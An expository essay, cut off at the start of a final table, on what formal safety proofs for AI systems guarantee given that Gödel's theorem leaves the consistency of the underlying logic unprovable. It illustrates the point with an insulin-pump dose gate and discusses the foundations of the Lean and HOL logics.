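# Safety guarantees for verified AI systems when the consistency of the underlying logic cannot be proved

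## What is a verified AI system, and what does Gödel's theorem say about its logic?

A verified AI system is one that someone has mathematically proved to have a stated safety property, usually with a computer checking the proof. The idea comes from formal methods, the branch of computer science that treats programs and circuits as mathematical objects and proves theorems about them. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) defines "Verified AI" as the goal of designing AI-based systems with "strong, ideally provable, assurances of correctness" against mathematically specified requirements.

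A proof covers every case that its assumptions allow, not just the cases somebody has tested. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) sets out an approach to AI safety based on such proofs. In the simplest form of this approach, a formal proof shows that an AI system, or just its output, meets a safety specification relative to a mathematical model of the world. The AI itself can remain a black box as long as the proof succeeds.

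But every proof is carried out in some logic, and in 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel announced that no consistent logic that includes a modest amount of arithmetic can prove its own consistency. Every guarantee of this kind therefore rests on an unproved assumption. The question is how much that matters compared with everything else that can go wrong with a verified system.

### An insulin pump with a gate

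People with type 1 diabetes have lost the cells that make insulin, so they have to take it, often through a pump. Too much insulin drives blood sugar dangerously low. Sarkar (2026), in *Interpretable Language Model for Closed-Loop Type 1 Diabetes Control*, trained language models to propose doses and explain them in plain words, and tested them on simulated patients. Because a language model can produce fluent nonsense, Sarkar gave it no direct access to the pump. A hard-coded layer intercepts each proposed dose, estimates how much insulin is still active in the body, and cuts the dose if it would take the patient over their cap.

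From here on, the example is a simplified variant of that design. An AI model proposes insulin doses, and a small program between the model and the pump, called the gate, blocks any dose that would take the total delivered in a four-hour window above a limit L. Suppose L is 10 units (an invented figure, not medical advice), and the pump delivered 4 units at noon and 3 at 1:30 p.m. If the model proposes another 4 units at 3:00, the total would be 11, so the gate blocks the dose. If the model proposes the same dose at 4:05, the noon dose is no longer in the window, so the total would be 7 and the gate allows the new dose.

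The limit applies to a running total because insulin keeps working for hours, so doses accumulate. The rule is still crude. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that static rules often miss the delayed danger of this "stacking", and uses a predicted glucose curve instead. But proofs about the crude rule can fit in a paragraph.

In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) built a gate for AI agents that handle customer requests such as refunds and flight changes. They wrote the rules in Lean, a programming language that can also check proofs, and proved that the gate admits an action only if it satisfies the formal meaning of the rules. On one benchmark, agents carried out at least 33 forbidden actions without the gate and none with it.

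### What there is to prove

A specification is a precise statement of what a system must or must not do. The insulin gate's specification is that W(t) ≤ L at every time t, where W(t) is the total dose delivered in the four hours up to time t.

When the pump starts, it has delivered nothing, so W is zero and the limit holds. Now suppose the limit holds at some moment. As time passes, old doses leave the window, so W cannot rise unless the pump delivers a new dose. The gate allows a dose only when the new total is at most L, so the limit always holds. Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, used the same pattern to show that a program never puts a message into a full buffer. The condition is true at the start, and no step of the program can make it false. The proof assumes nothing about the AI model, so the limit holds even if the model is badly broken.

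Lamport also named this kind of claim a "safety property". A safety property states that something will not happen, and a liveness property states that something must happen. The gate's safety property is that the total never exceeds L, and a natural liveness property is that every permitted dose is eventually delivered. The gate needs both, because one that blocked every dose would satisfy the safety property but leave the patient without insulin.

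Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made the distinction exact. If a run of the system violates a safety property, the bad thing happens at an identifiable point, and nothing afterwards can repair it. A liveness property can still be satisfied after any finite part of a run, because the good thing may still happen. They proved that every property of a program's runs is a combination of one safety property and one liveness property. In medicine, this means that a requirement with a deadline, such as "the pump delivers every permitted dose within five minutes", is a safety property, because a failure can be identified once the five minutes have passed. If the requirement says only that the pump eventually delivers each dose, it is a liveness property, and a dose delivered a month later would satisfy it.

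### From axioms to a running pump

The two-step argument above is informal, so a computer cannot check it, though it should persuade a careful reader. To build a verified gate from it, a developer needs several things, each of which depends on the one before.

The underlying logic is a theory, written T here, which consists of a set of axioms and rules of inference. One such theory is Peano arithmetic, which has axioms for zero, counting up by one, addition, multiplication, and proof by induction. Another is ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which suffices for nearly all ordinary mathematics. A machine can use these theories because an algorithm can decide whether a given statement is an axiom and whether a given step follows a rule. A formal proof in T is a finite list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule.

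A proof checker is a program that accepts or rejects such proofs. Developers rarely write the full list of steps by hand. In Lean, they write a script, other software expands it into a complete formal proof, and a small component called the kernel checks the result. Lean's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that an error in the software that builds the proof does no harm by itself, since the kernel would reject the faulty proof. However, the kernel can also have bugs.

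An accepted proof establishes only a theorem about a mathematical description. Seshia and colleagues list three inputs to verification: a model of the system, a model of its environment, and the property to prove. The environment model in the gate's proof assumes, for example, that the patient gets insulin from nowhere else. "When the pump starts it has delivered nothing" is true of the pump, but a patient who injected 6 units by hand an hour earlier already has insulin in their body.

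The trusted base is everything that the proof does not cover but that must work correctly for the proof to apply to the real device. For a piece of mathematics, this can be just the checker. Running verified Lean code adds the compiler, the C++ runtime, the code generator and any outside code linked into the program. An insulin pump adds its processor, clock and motor. Sankar and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee for their gate assumes that the software feeding it facts reports them faithfully and that every consequential action passes through it. Their proofs also do not catch mistakes made in translating the written policy into Lean.

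Most of these layers are engineering, and engineers can test them, replace them or verify them in turn. The bottom one is different.

### What a contradiction would do

A theory T is consistent if there is no statement A such that T proves both A and not-A. In ordinary logic, a theory that proves a contradiction proves every statement, so a contradiction in a remote part of set theory would make any claim about an insulin pump provable. To see why, suppose T proves both A and not-A, and let B be any statement. From A, T proves "A or B". From "A or B" and not-A, it proves B.

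An inconsistent theory proves every statement. It proves that a gate never exceeds its limit L, even if the gate's code omits the comparison with L, and it also proves that the same gate exceeds L every day. If T is inconsistent, a proof in T of a safety property is therefore no evidence about how the pump behaves.

It would be good, then, to have a proof that T is consistent, and the obvious place to look for one is T itself.

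### Gödel's second incompleteness theorem

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem closes off that route. Let T be a theory that meets three conditions:

- T is consistent.
- An algorithm can decide what counts as an axiom of T.
- T contains enough arithmetic to reason about formal proofs.

Then T does not prove Con(T), the sentence of arithmetic which states that T is consistent.

Any theory that a proof checker can use meets the second condition, since otherwise the checker could not check proofs in it. The third is mild. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, the standard proofs need roughly primitive recursive arithmetic, which is considerably weaker than Peano arithmetic. Some useful theories, such as the arithmetic of addition without multiplication, are too weak to meet the third condition. Lean's logic can express most of mathematics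 and is far stronger than the condition requires.

The proof is surprisingly short in outline.

1. Sentences and proofs are strings of symbols, so one can give each of them a number. Checking a proof becomes a calculation with whole numbers, and arithmetic can express the claim that some number codes a proof in T of the sentence A. Call this claim Prov(A). Con(T) is then the sentence "not Prov(0 = 1)".
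2. Gödel constructed a sentence G for which T proves "G if and only if not Prov(G)". In other words, G is equivalent to the claim that T does not prove G.
3. If T is consistent, T does not prove G. Suppose it did. Then a proof of G exists, T can confirm this by calculation, and so T proves Prov(G). But T also proves G, and with it, by step 2, "not Prov(G)". That is a contradiction.
4. Step 3 uses only elementary reasoning about finite strings, which T can reproduce. So T proves "if Con(T), then not Prov(G)".
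5. Now suppose T proves Con(T). By step 4 it proves "not Prov(G)", hence by step 2 it proves G, and by step 3 it is inconsistent. A consistent T therefore does not prove Con(T).

All the work is in step 4, which Gödel only sketched. It relies on three facts about Prov: if T proves A, then T proves Prov(A); T proves that Prov(A) and Prov("if A then B") together give Prov(B); and T proves that Prov(A) implies Prov(Prov(A)). Proving the third takes about a dozen pages of what the textbook chapter *The Unprovability of Consistency* calls "tedious tinkering". The same three facts yield Löb's theorem, which matters for AI systems that modify themselves. *A Mechanised Proof of Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems using Nominal Isabelle* (Paulson, 2015) describes the first computer-checked version of the whole argument, which Paulson released in November 2013. The proofs of both incompleteness theorems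 took nearly 12,400 lines in total, and while writing them Paulson found gaps and errors in the published proofs.

The theorem concerns only what T proves. It leaves open whether people can have excellent reasons, or even a proof in another theory, for believing that T is consistent. The other theory has to go beyond T in some respect, because T already proves everything a weaker theory does. This defeated the mathematician David Hilbert's hope of securing all of mathematics from a small and uncontroversial part of it. One can add Con(T) to T as a new axiom. The enlarged theory proves Con(T) in one line, but it does not prove its own consistency, so the same question arises for the enlarged theory. The developers of Lean also warn that an added axiom can be used to prove even false propositions, and that Lean cannot check whether new axioms are consistent.

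### Consistent is less than sound

Consistency is also weaker than soundness. A theory is sound if everything it proves is true. A sound theory is consistent, because A and not-A cannot both be true, but a consistent theory can be unsound. For example, if Peano arithmetic is consistent, Gödel's theorem shows that it cannot prove its own consistency, so adding the axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent" produces no contradiction. The resulting theory is consistent but has a false axiom. It proves that some number encodes a proof of 0 = 1 in Peano arithmetic, although no such number exists. A patient needs the gate's safety property to be true, and consistency alone does not guarantee that every theorem is true.

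Even if Gödel's theorem were false, a theory's proof of its own consistency would offer little reassurance. An inconsistent theory proves every statement, including the statement that it is consistent, so anyone who doubted T would have no reason to be persuaded by T's proof of Con(T). Given the theorem, such a proof would show that T is inconsistent, provided T meets the other two conditions.

Suppose the insulin gate's specification is right, the kernel has accepted the proof, and the pump does exactly what the program tells it to do. The guarantee that no patient will ever receive more than L units in four hours still depends on T being consistent, because a proof in an inconsistent theory is not evidence about the pump. The Lean manual lists what a user must still trust after the strictest check Lean's developers offer, and the first item is the soundness of Lean's logic. Further proofs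 in T will not remove the need for this trust, and a proof in a stronger theory requires the same trust in that theory.

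## What does a safety proof establish if the logic's consistency is only assumed?

A developer who cannot prove that T is consistent can still assume it. This assumption is exactly strong enough to guarantee that the pump obeys a dose limit whenever T proves that it does. A proof in T that the pump eventually delivers each permitted dose needs a stronger assumption, because a consistent theory can prove false theorems of this kind.

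### Why consistency is enough for the dose limit

The dose limit can be stated as a claim about whole numbers. The pump's clock ticks at fixed intervals and the pump delivers insulin in small fixed increments, so everything the AI model has proposed up to a given moment forms a finite list. We call such a list a history and give each history a number. Safe(n) is the claim that when the gate processes history number n, the total dose over any four hours stays at or below L. The specification is "for every n, Safe(n)".

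The whole argument depends on the fact that a computer can determine whether Safe(n) holds for any particular n. It runs the gate's program on the history, adds up the doses and compares the totals with L.

1. T proves "for every n, Safe(n)". This is the theorem that the proof checker accepted.
2. Suppose that the gate's program nevertheless breaks the limit on some history, number k.
3. Then a finite computation shows the failure. T can reproduce each step of that computation, so T proves "not Safe(k)".
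4. T also proves Safe(k), by putting k for n in the theorem from step 1.
5. So T is inconsistent. If T is in fact consistent, there is no such k, and the program keeps to the limit on every history.

A gate with a programming error might let through 4 units at noon, 3 at 1:30 and 4 at 3:00. Any theory with basic arithmetic proves that these times fall within four hours and that 4 + 3 + 4 is more than 10. A consistent theory therefore cannot also prove that this gate never lets through more than 10 units in any four-hour period.

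Step 3 uses a general fact about computation. *Relative normalization* (Dowek and Miquel, 2023) states it for primitive recursive relations, roughly those that a program can decide using only loops whose length is fixed in advance. A consistent theory that can express basic operations on finite strings proves exactly the true instances of such relations. Turning the record of the computation into a formal derivation gives the proof of a true instance.

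The post *consistency of PA?* on the Foundations of Mathematics mailing list uses the example of Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If the conjecture were false, some even number would be a counterexample, and Robinson's Q, a minimal arithmetic with no induction, would be enough to refute the conjecture. So any reasonable system that proves the conjecture consistent with Peano arithmetic must also prove the conjecture itself.

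This is a large part of why Hilbert cared about consistency. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hilbert's Program*, he separated "real" statements, which a calculation can check directly, from "ideal" ones, which involve the infinite. A consistency proof was supposed to show that every real statement proved by ideal methods is true. In 1928 he argued that it would do the same for general statements of the form "for every n".

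Consistency is also the weakest assumption one could make here. An inconsistent theory proves 0 = 1, which is false and easy to check. So T is consistent if and only if all its Π1 theorems are true, where a Π1 statement says that a checkable condition holds of every whole number. *Incompleteness in the finite domain* (Pudlák, 2016) treats Con(T) as the Π1-reflection principle for T, the principle that T's Π1 theorems are true. The argument for this equivalence is elementary enough that, once the safety proof exists, a weak arithmetic can prove "if T is consistent, the gate never exceeds L", so a developer can assert that conditional without trusting T.

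Suppose a pump with a proved gate delivered 11 units in four hours, even though the checker, the compiler, the clock and the motor all worked. The pump's log and the safety proof would then together give an explicit contradiction in T. In practice, a log showing 11 units would far more probably be due to a faulty clock than to an inconsistency in T.

### Why it is not enough for liveness

Let ZFC* be ZFC plus the axiom "ZFC is inconsistent". If ZFC is consistent, then so is ZFC*, as with the same construction for Peano arithmetic.

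A program can search for a contradiction in ZFC by checking every finite string of symbols in order and halting if it finds a ZFC proof of 0 = 1. ZFC* proves that this program halts, because that claim is equivalent to the new axiom. If ZFC is consistent, the program runs forever, so ZFC* is a consistent theory that proves a false liveness claim.

An insulin pump could run this search each time its gate permits a dose, and deliver the dose only once the search finishes. ZFC* proves that the pump eventually delivers every permitted dose, but the search never finishes, so the patient never gets any insulin. ZFC* also proves that the gate never exceeds L, and that proof is correct.

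The earlier argument fails at step 3 because a finite computation can show that a gate has broken its limit, but running a program for a finite number of steps can't show that it will never stop. For each number of steps, ZFC* proves that the search has not halted by then, which is compatible with its halting later. ZFC* also proves that the search does eventually halt.

This example works even for someone who doubts set theory. Solovay (2004), in *PA is consistent*, gave the version that uses Peano arithmetic instead of ZFC, and added that Robinson's Q also works. With Q, the whole argument can be carried out in primitive recursive arithmetic, a weak theory that most logicians regard as safe.

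What liveness needs is a stronger assumption, which logicians call Σ1-soundness: whenever T proves that some computation halts, it really does halt. Suppose T proves that after every history in which the gate permits a dose, there is a later tick at which the pump delivers it. For any particular history, this is a claim that a certain computation halts, namely the one that runs the gate forward until delivery. If T is Σ1-sound, the claim is true. (This assumes that later proposals cannot hold up a dose the gate has already permitted. Otherwise the statement would have to cover infinite sequences of future proposals, and it would no longer be a simple halting claim.)

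Logicians run into the same gap. Dowek and Miquel studied normalization, the property that every proof in a theory reaches a simplest form after finitely many simplifications. Translating a theory into another theory, U, usually shows that the first is consistent if U is. But normalization is a claim that a process stops, so their theorem needs the stronger assumption that U is 1-consistent (another name for Σ1-sound).

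Some claims, such as "after some point, the pump never again delays a dose", need more than that. In the 1994 Usenet thread *Consistency is a piddling condition*, one participant asked whether omega-consistency, which is stronger than Σ1-soundness, would guarantee that every statement of arithmetic provable in ZFC is true. Mike Oliver of UCLA answered that it would not.

Engineers can usually avoid this problem by proving a deadline, which the patient needs anyway, instead of eventual delivery. "The pump delivers every permitted dose within five minutes" is a safety property, and a computer can check it for any given history, so if the logic is consistent and proves the property, the property is true. ZFC* proves that the rigged pump eventually delivers each dose, but if ZFC* is consistent, it cannot prove any particular deadline.

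However, consistency is enough only for safety properties whose violations a finite computation can confirm. The dose limit is one of these, and so are most rules simple enough for a gate to enforce. Alpern and Schneider's definition of safety also includes other properties, because it requires a violation to happen at an identifiable point but does not require that a computation can recognize it. Suppose an AI agent has the rule "never start a program that will run forever". The agent breaks the rule at the moment it starts such a program, and nothing afterwards can repair that, so this is a safety property. Yet ZFC* proves that the agent is allowed to start the search for a contradiction.

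### What this means for a proof in Lean

ZFC* is an artificial theory that nobody would use to verify a pump, but it shows why a developer should be careful with the reassurance that one theory is consistent if another is. Bresolin and Mamino (2026) make this point about Lean in *Reflections on Trusting Lean*. Earlier work by Werner and Carneiro had shown that Lean's logic is consistent if and only if a certain extension of ZFC is. The extension adds infinitely many inaccessible cardinals, which are infinite sets so large that ZFC cannot prove they exist. But ZFC* is also consistent if and only if ZFC is, and a proof in ZFC* would persuade hardly anyone.

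Bresolin and Mamino proved the finer result that Lean's logic and the extended set theory prove exactly the same sentences of second-order arithmetic, the language for statements about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers. The gate's two properties, that it delivers every dose and that it never exceeds L, can both be stated in that language. Anyone who accepts what the extended set theory proves about numbers should therefore accept a Lean proof of either one. The next section discusses whether to accept the set theory.

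### Bounded consistency

A theory T that meets Gödel's conditions cannot prove its own consistency, but it can prove that it has no short proof of a contradiction. Con(T, n) denotes the statement that T has no proof of a contradiction with at most n symbols.

For a fixed n, there are only finitely many strings of that length. If T is consistent, it can therefore prove Con(T, n) by listing every string and checking that none is a proof of a contradiction. But with two symbols and n = 1,000, there are more than 10³⁰⁰ strings, far too many to check.

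In 1979 the logician Harvey Friedman asked whether T has proofs of Con(T, n) whose length is bounded by a polynomial in n, such as n² or n³. He showed that any proof of Con(T, n) in T has length at least n^ε for some fixed ε > 0. Pudlák proved in 1986 that polynomial-length proofs exist for a large class of theories, including Peano arithmetic and Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory. If the bound were n², Con(T, 1000) would have a proof of at most about a million symbols.

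The method adapts the usual argument that a theory is consistent, which is that its axioms are true and its rules lead only from truths to truths, so no proof can end in the false statement 0 = 1. T cannot give this argument itself, because it would need a definition of truth that covers all of its own sentences, and no consistent theory of this kind has one. But a proof with at most n symbols contains only formulas of limited complexity, and T can define truth for those. Pudlák's contribution was to write these partial definitions economically and to bound the length of the proofs that they work as definitions of truth.

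This is compatible with Gödel's theorem. T proves Con(T, 1), Con(T, 2), Con(T, 3) and so on, and these statements together mean that T is consistent. But each has its own proof, the proofs get longer as n grows, and no single finite proof contains them all. *Reflection principles, propositional proof systems, and theories* (2020) includes the stronger result that even a weak arithmetic proves that, for every n, T has a proof of Con(T, n). To conclude from this that T is consistent, a proof in T would need the principle that every statement of this kind provable in T is true, and T lacks that principle.

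*On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Nondeterministic Complexity and Related Classes* (2026) explains that Friedman's lower bound gives another proof of Gödel's theorem. If T proved its full consistency, each Con(T, n) would follow by substituting n into that theorem. That proof would be barely longer than n written in binary, which is 40 digits when n is a trillion. For large n, this length is less than n^ε, so Friedman's bound rules out such a proof.

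A proof in T that T has no contradiction below a certain length gives no more reassurance about T than a proof of Con(T) in T would. If T had a contradiction 1,000 symbols long, that contradiction would yield a proof, only slightly longer than 1,000 symbols, that T has no contradiction shorter than a million symbols. Pudlák writes that a consistency proof in a theory that we do not already believe to be consistent "would be useless".

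A proof of Con(T, n) for large n would be worth much more if it came from a weaker theory that people trust more than T. Chow (2018), in *The Consistency of Arithmetic*, imagines a reader called Ulphia, who finds statements about all numbers meaningless and asks only whether a contradiction of feasible length exists. A pump manufacturer has roughly the same concern. Pudlák and others conjecture that if T is sufficiently stronger than the trusted theory, the trusted theory's proofs of Con(T, n) grow faster than any polynomial in n. Chow points out that any proof one could show Ulphia would then rule out only contradictions much shorter than the proof itself.

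Nobody has proved this conjecture, and a proof would be a major result because it would imply that P ≠ NP. (P versus NP is the question of whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve.) P versus NP was still publicly unsolved in late November 2026, although *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reported on rumors of unpublished breakthroughs.

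Some theories do have short proofs of bounded consistency for a theory stronger than themselves. *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (Freund and Pakhomov, 2017) shows that Peano arithmetic has them for Peano arithmetic plus a weakened statement of its own consistency. *Toward a Characterization of Simulation Between Arithmetic Theories* (Monroe, 2026) gives a sufficient condition for a broad class of theories. If a weak arithmetic proves that adding an axiom to a theory S cannot make a consistent S inconsistent, then S has polynomial-length proofs of bounded consistency for the enlarged theory. This condition applies only to axioms that add no risk of contradiction, which limits its usefulness. The most important case, S plus the statement that S is consistent, remains open.

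### A fixed time horizon

A pump runs for a limited time, so the patient needs a guarantee only for that period. If the gate makes one decision a minute for four years, the guarantee must cover about 2.1 million decisions.

With the horizon fixed, "for every history" covers only finitely many cases. Hilbert thought that such statements needed no defense. His example, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, was that there is a prime between p + 1 and p! + 1 for a given large prime p. That claim abbreviates a long list of alternatives, each of which someone could check. The four-year dose limit is finite in the same way, and if it is true, Robinson's Q proves it without induction or set theory.

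But the proof in Q could be extremely long. If the AI model can propose any of 100 doses each minute, there are 100 raised to the power of 2.1 million possible histories, a number with 4.2 million digits. Stronger axioms shorten the proof, and with induction it takes only a paragraph.

The gate's safety proof needs only a weak form of induction. The condition W ≤ L contains no "for every" or "there exists", and primitive recursive arithmetic allows induction on such conditions. So a developer who worries that ZFC or Lean's logic is inconsistent can prove this gate safe in that far weaker theory, even with no time horizon. Larger systems may have correctness proofs that use more mathematics, and the horizon helps with those in another way.

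A guarantee that covers only a limited period needs a weaker assumption than full consistency. By the five steps above, if the gate fails on a history of manageable length, then T has a contradiction of manageable length, made up of the safety proof and a formal record of the failing run. Pudlák relies on a similar fact, that T can confirm a finite check with a proof only polynomially longer than the check. Suppose, for illustration, that the safety proof has 10 million symbols and the formal record of any four-year run has at most 10 trillion. Then the four-year guarantee requires only that T has no contradiction shorter than about 10 trillion symbols.

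This qualifies the claim that a proof in an inconsistent theory is no evidence about the pump. Even if T were inconsistent, the four-year guarantee would still be true if the shortest contradiction in T were longer than that bound. The bounded assumption is much weaker than Con(T), but it is still an assumption, since nobody can search through all proofs of that length and relying on T's own proof of it would be circular.

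### Long proofs and short proofs

Verified software often comes with very long formal proofs. In a September 2005 mailing-list comment, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on AI risk, granted that proof does not bring certainty, because the axioms might be inconsistent. But he valued proof because, if the axioms are consistent, ten thousand steps are as reliable as ten: "There are no independent sources of failure." Luke Muehlhauser, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), quoted the comment in the notes to MIRI's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013).

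In other kinds of reasoning, the risk of error grows with the number of steps. If each step has a 99.9% chance of being right, independently of the rest, then ten steps are all right about 99% of the time, but ten thousand steps only about once in 22,000 times. In a formal proof, every step relies on the same assumption about T, so the risk from that assumption does not grow with the length of the proof. Yudkowsky had in mind an AI system that rewrites its own code and proves each rewrite correct, where a small risk at every rewrite would soon add up.

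The remark is correct for ideal proofs of safety properties. For liveness, it requires Σ1-soundness instead of consistency, since ZFC* proves in a few steps that the search for a contradiction halts. Length does matter a little to someone who is unsure whether T is consistent. A short proof about a short run can be wrong only if T has a short contradiction, while a very long proof can be wrong even if T has only long ones.

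Actual proofs have to be checked by a person or a program, and either can miss an error. MIRI's article gives the example of a digital signature scheme that Boldyreva and colleagues published in 2007 with a four-page security proof. Two years later, Hwang and colleagues showed that the scheme was easy to break. The proof contained an error that nobody had noticed, which was an ordinary mistake and did not involve any inconsistency in mathematics. When people check proofs by hand, each additional page gives them another chance to miss something. Proof-checking programs don't get tired, but a longer proof exercises more of their code and is therefore more likely to trigger a bug.

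## What reasons are there to believe the logic is consistent?

The evidence that T is consistent has to come from outside T. Part of it is mathematical, since other theories can prove T consistent, and the rest is historical. Mathematicians have used the main theories for about a century without finding a contradiction, while several others were found to be inconsistent within a few years of publication.

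### Higher-order logic

Several proof checkers, including HOL Light, HOL4 and Isabelle/HOL, use higher-order logic. This logic sorts objects into types: individuals, truth values, functions from individuals to truth values (in effect, sets of individuals), functions on those functions, and so on. An axiom of infinity states that there are infinitely many individuals.

Gödel's theorem rules out a direct proof in HOL Light that its own logic is consistent. *Towards self-verification of HOL Light* (Harrison, 2006) instead uses HOL Light to prove that its logic is consistent once the axiom of infinity is removed, and then adds one axiom to HOL Light to prove that the full original logic is consistent.

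Both proofs use a model, which is a structure in which all the axioms are true. The rules of inference preserve truth, so every theorem is true in the model and no contradiction can be proved. Without the axiom of infinity, a model with a single individual is enough. It has two functions from individuals to truth values, four from truth values to truth values, and finitely many objects of every other type. Full HOL Light can define this model because it has infinite sets, and a single infinite set can contain all these finite collections.

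With infinitely many individuals, the types keep growing, from the natural numbers to all sets of natural numbers, then to all sets of those sets, and so on. The model needs one set big enough to hold every stage. HOL Light cannot prove that such a set exists, so Harrison adds an axiom that it does. This assumption is modest by the standards of set theory, because ZF (ZFC without the axiom of choice) proves that the set exists.

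Harrison verified a simplified core of the program but left out the rules for defining new constants and types. In *Self-Formalisation of Higher-Order Logic*, Kumar and colleagues added those rules and verified a kernel written in a real programming language. In *Candle*, Abrahamsson, Myreen and Kumar (2025) extended the proof down to machine code, so that it covers every fact the running program exports. These projects prove soundness under the explicit assumption that a large enough universe of sets exists. Kumar and colleagues mention one checker, Milawa, whose logic is so much weaker that HOL4 could prove it sound without this assumption.

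*HOL in HOL* (Benzmüller and Kirchner, 2026) shows where the stronger theory becomes necessary. It compares two ways of saying that there are infinitely many individuals. One is an endless list of sentences saying that there are at least two individuals, at least three, and so on. Any single proof uses only finitely many of these sentences, and a large enough finite model makes those true. Ordinary Isabelle/HOL can therefore prove the whole list consistent without constructing an infinite model.

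The other way is to use a single axiom, due to the mathematician Richard Dedekind, which states that some function sends different individuals to different individuals and yet misses at least one. Adding 1 does this on the natural numbers, since it never gives 0. No function does it on a finite set, so a finite model cannot show that the axiom is consistent. Benzmüller and Kirchner argue from Gödel's theorem that plain Isabelle/HOL cannot prove the consistency of higher-order logic with this axiom and the axiom of choice. They left this argument informal but machine-checked their other results, including a proof of that consistency after adding set theory to Isabelle/HOL.

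The model of higher-order logic uses only a tiny part of the set theory that ZFC provides. Every type in the model lies within finitely many steps of the natural numbers, where a step means taking all subsets of what one already has. A developer who works in higher-order logic therefore assumes much less than one who works in Lean.

### Lean's logic

Lean and Coq (now called Rocq) use dependent type theory, in which types are members of larger types called universes. *Touring the MetaCoq Project* (Sozeau, 2021) explains that, because of Gödel's theorem, one can only hope to prove the theory with n universes consistent in a theory with n + 1 universes.

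The MetaCoq project uses Coq to verify a checker for nearly all of Coq's logic. It assumes normalization, which means that simplifying a proof always comes to an end. This assumption is the unprovable part, because normalization typically implies that the logic is sound, as Adjedj, Lennon-Bertrand and colleagues (2023) point out in *Martin-Löf à la Coq*. They proved normalization, instead of assuming it, for a smaller type theory with one universe. Their proof used a few more universes and no axioms beyond the same kind of type theory.

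In 2019, Mario Carneiro described a model of Lean's logic in set theory. Each of Lean's universes corresponds to an inaccessible cardinal, an uncountable size that one cannot reach by taking all subsets of a smaller set or by combining fewer than that many smaller sets. The sets below an inaccessible cardinal satisfy all the axioms of ZFC, so if even one such cardinal exists, ZFC is consistent. This is why ZFC cannot prove that any exist. Any particular Lean proof uses only finitely many universes, so it needs only finitely many of these cardinals.

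Carneiro's model was for Lean 3. In *Lean4Lean*, Carneiro (2024) warned that the soundness proof is "no longer directly applicable" to Lean 4, because two new features, nested inductive types and eta for structures, change the theory significantly. Nested inductive types let a user define, for example, a tree in which each node holds a list of trees. Eta for structures makes a record equal by definition to the record rebuilt from its fields. Carneiro also found an error in the 2019 proof that each expression has essentially one type. The error does not affect the soundness proof, which can be done another way, but it leaves unproved a fact needed to prove a Lean checker correct. I would be surprised if either feature caused a contradiction in the theory, but the published proof does not rule it out.

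Bresolin and Mamino connected Lean to set theory more closely than a consistency proof does. Suppose set theory with inaccessible cardinals proves some statement about whole numbers, such as the gate's safety property. Lean can construct a model of that set theory, and the statement is true of the model's numbers. Bresolin and Mamino proved formally in Lean that these numbers match Lean's own, so Lean proves the statement too. Conversely, set theory contains Carneiro's model of Lean, whose numbers match those of set theory, so set theory proves any statement about whole numbers that Lean proves.

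Equal consistency alone does not guarantee that the numbers match. Lean can also construct a model of ZFC plus "ZFC is inconsistent", and the numbers in that model include one that supposedly codes a contradiction in ZFC, which no number in Lean does. Because the numbers do match, decades of experience with set theory count as evidence for what Lean proves about numbers. However, the proof relies on Carneiro's description of Lean's logic, so the warning about Lean 4's new features applies here too.

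The consistency of type theory would still be a strong assumption without the axiom of choice. *CIC + EM ⊢ Con(ZF)* (2026) shows that type theory with the law of excluded middle but without choice already proves that ZF is consistent.

### Do consistency proofs assume their conclusion?

Paulson objects that most consistency proofs "more or less assume the desired conclusion". Proving a logic L consistent normally requires a theory that contains L and something more, so anyone who doubts L will doubt that theory too. Paulson thinks mathematicians accept ZF on little more than intuition and experience.

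Per Martin-Löf's first type theory, from 1971, was inconsistent even though it came with a proof of normalization, which would have implied consistency. The theory had a type of all types, including itself, and Jean-Yves Girard soon derived a contradiction in it. The normalization proof did not reveal the problem because its informal reasoning relied on a similar assumption.

Gerhard Gentzen's 1936 proof that Peano arithmetic is consistent is a good test of Paulson's objection. An easier proof relies on the axioms being true of the natural numbers, since truths cannot contradict each other, but it would not persuade anyone who doubts the axioms. Gentzen instead assigned a measure of complexity to every formal proof in arithmetic and showed how to turn any proof of a contradiction into another with a lower measure. Repeating this would give a sequence of measures that decreases forever, and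 Gentzen argued that no such sequence exists.

The measures are ordinals, which extend the whole numbers. For example, take a pair of whole numbers where each move either lowers the second number, or lowers the first and resets the second to any value. From (2, 5) one might move to (2, 4) and then to (1, 1,000,000). The second number can rise by any amount, but only when the first one drops, so every such sequence ends. Gentzen needed the same fact for much longer orderings, built from towers of exponents of any finite height. The limit of these towers is called ε₀.

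The rest of the proof needs only primitive recursive arithmetic. Peano arithmetic proves that descending sequences end for towers of any one fixed height, but by Gödel's theorem it cannot prove this for all heights at once.

So Gentzen's proof does not assume what it sets out to prove. His theory allows induction only on simple conditions, though along a longer ordering, ε₀, and it does not prove every theorem of Peano arithmetic. The proof is informative for someone who is uneasy about induction on complicated statements but can see why the sequences of measures must end, though not for someone who finds ε₀ more doubtful than ordinary induction. It is little help with Lean, because ZFC is far stronger than the theories to which logicians extended Gentzen's method in the twentieth century.

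Paulson's word "most" allows for other exceptions, and he mechanized one of them. *The Relative Consistency of the Axiom of Choice Mechanized Using Isabelle/ZF* formalizes Gödel's proof that if ZF is consistent, it stays consistent when one adds the axiom of choice. The premise concerns the weaker theory, so the result rules out the worry that choice could introduce a contradiction that was not already there.

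Even a consistency proof that assumes a lot can catch mistakes in the details of a logic. Harrison reports that early versions of the HOL system let users define a constant in terms of a type that did not appear in the constant's own type. Suppose a user defines c as the statement "type α has exactly one member", where α can stand for any type. Then c is true when α has one member and false when α is the type of truth values, so the logic is inconsistent. Even someone who trusts set theory has reason to worry about such a mistake, and trying to build a set-theoretic model exposes it immediately, because the model would have to give c a single value.

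### Theories that turned out to be inconsistent

| Theory | Published | Contradiction found by | Source of the trouble |
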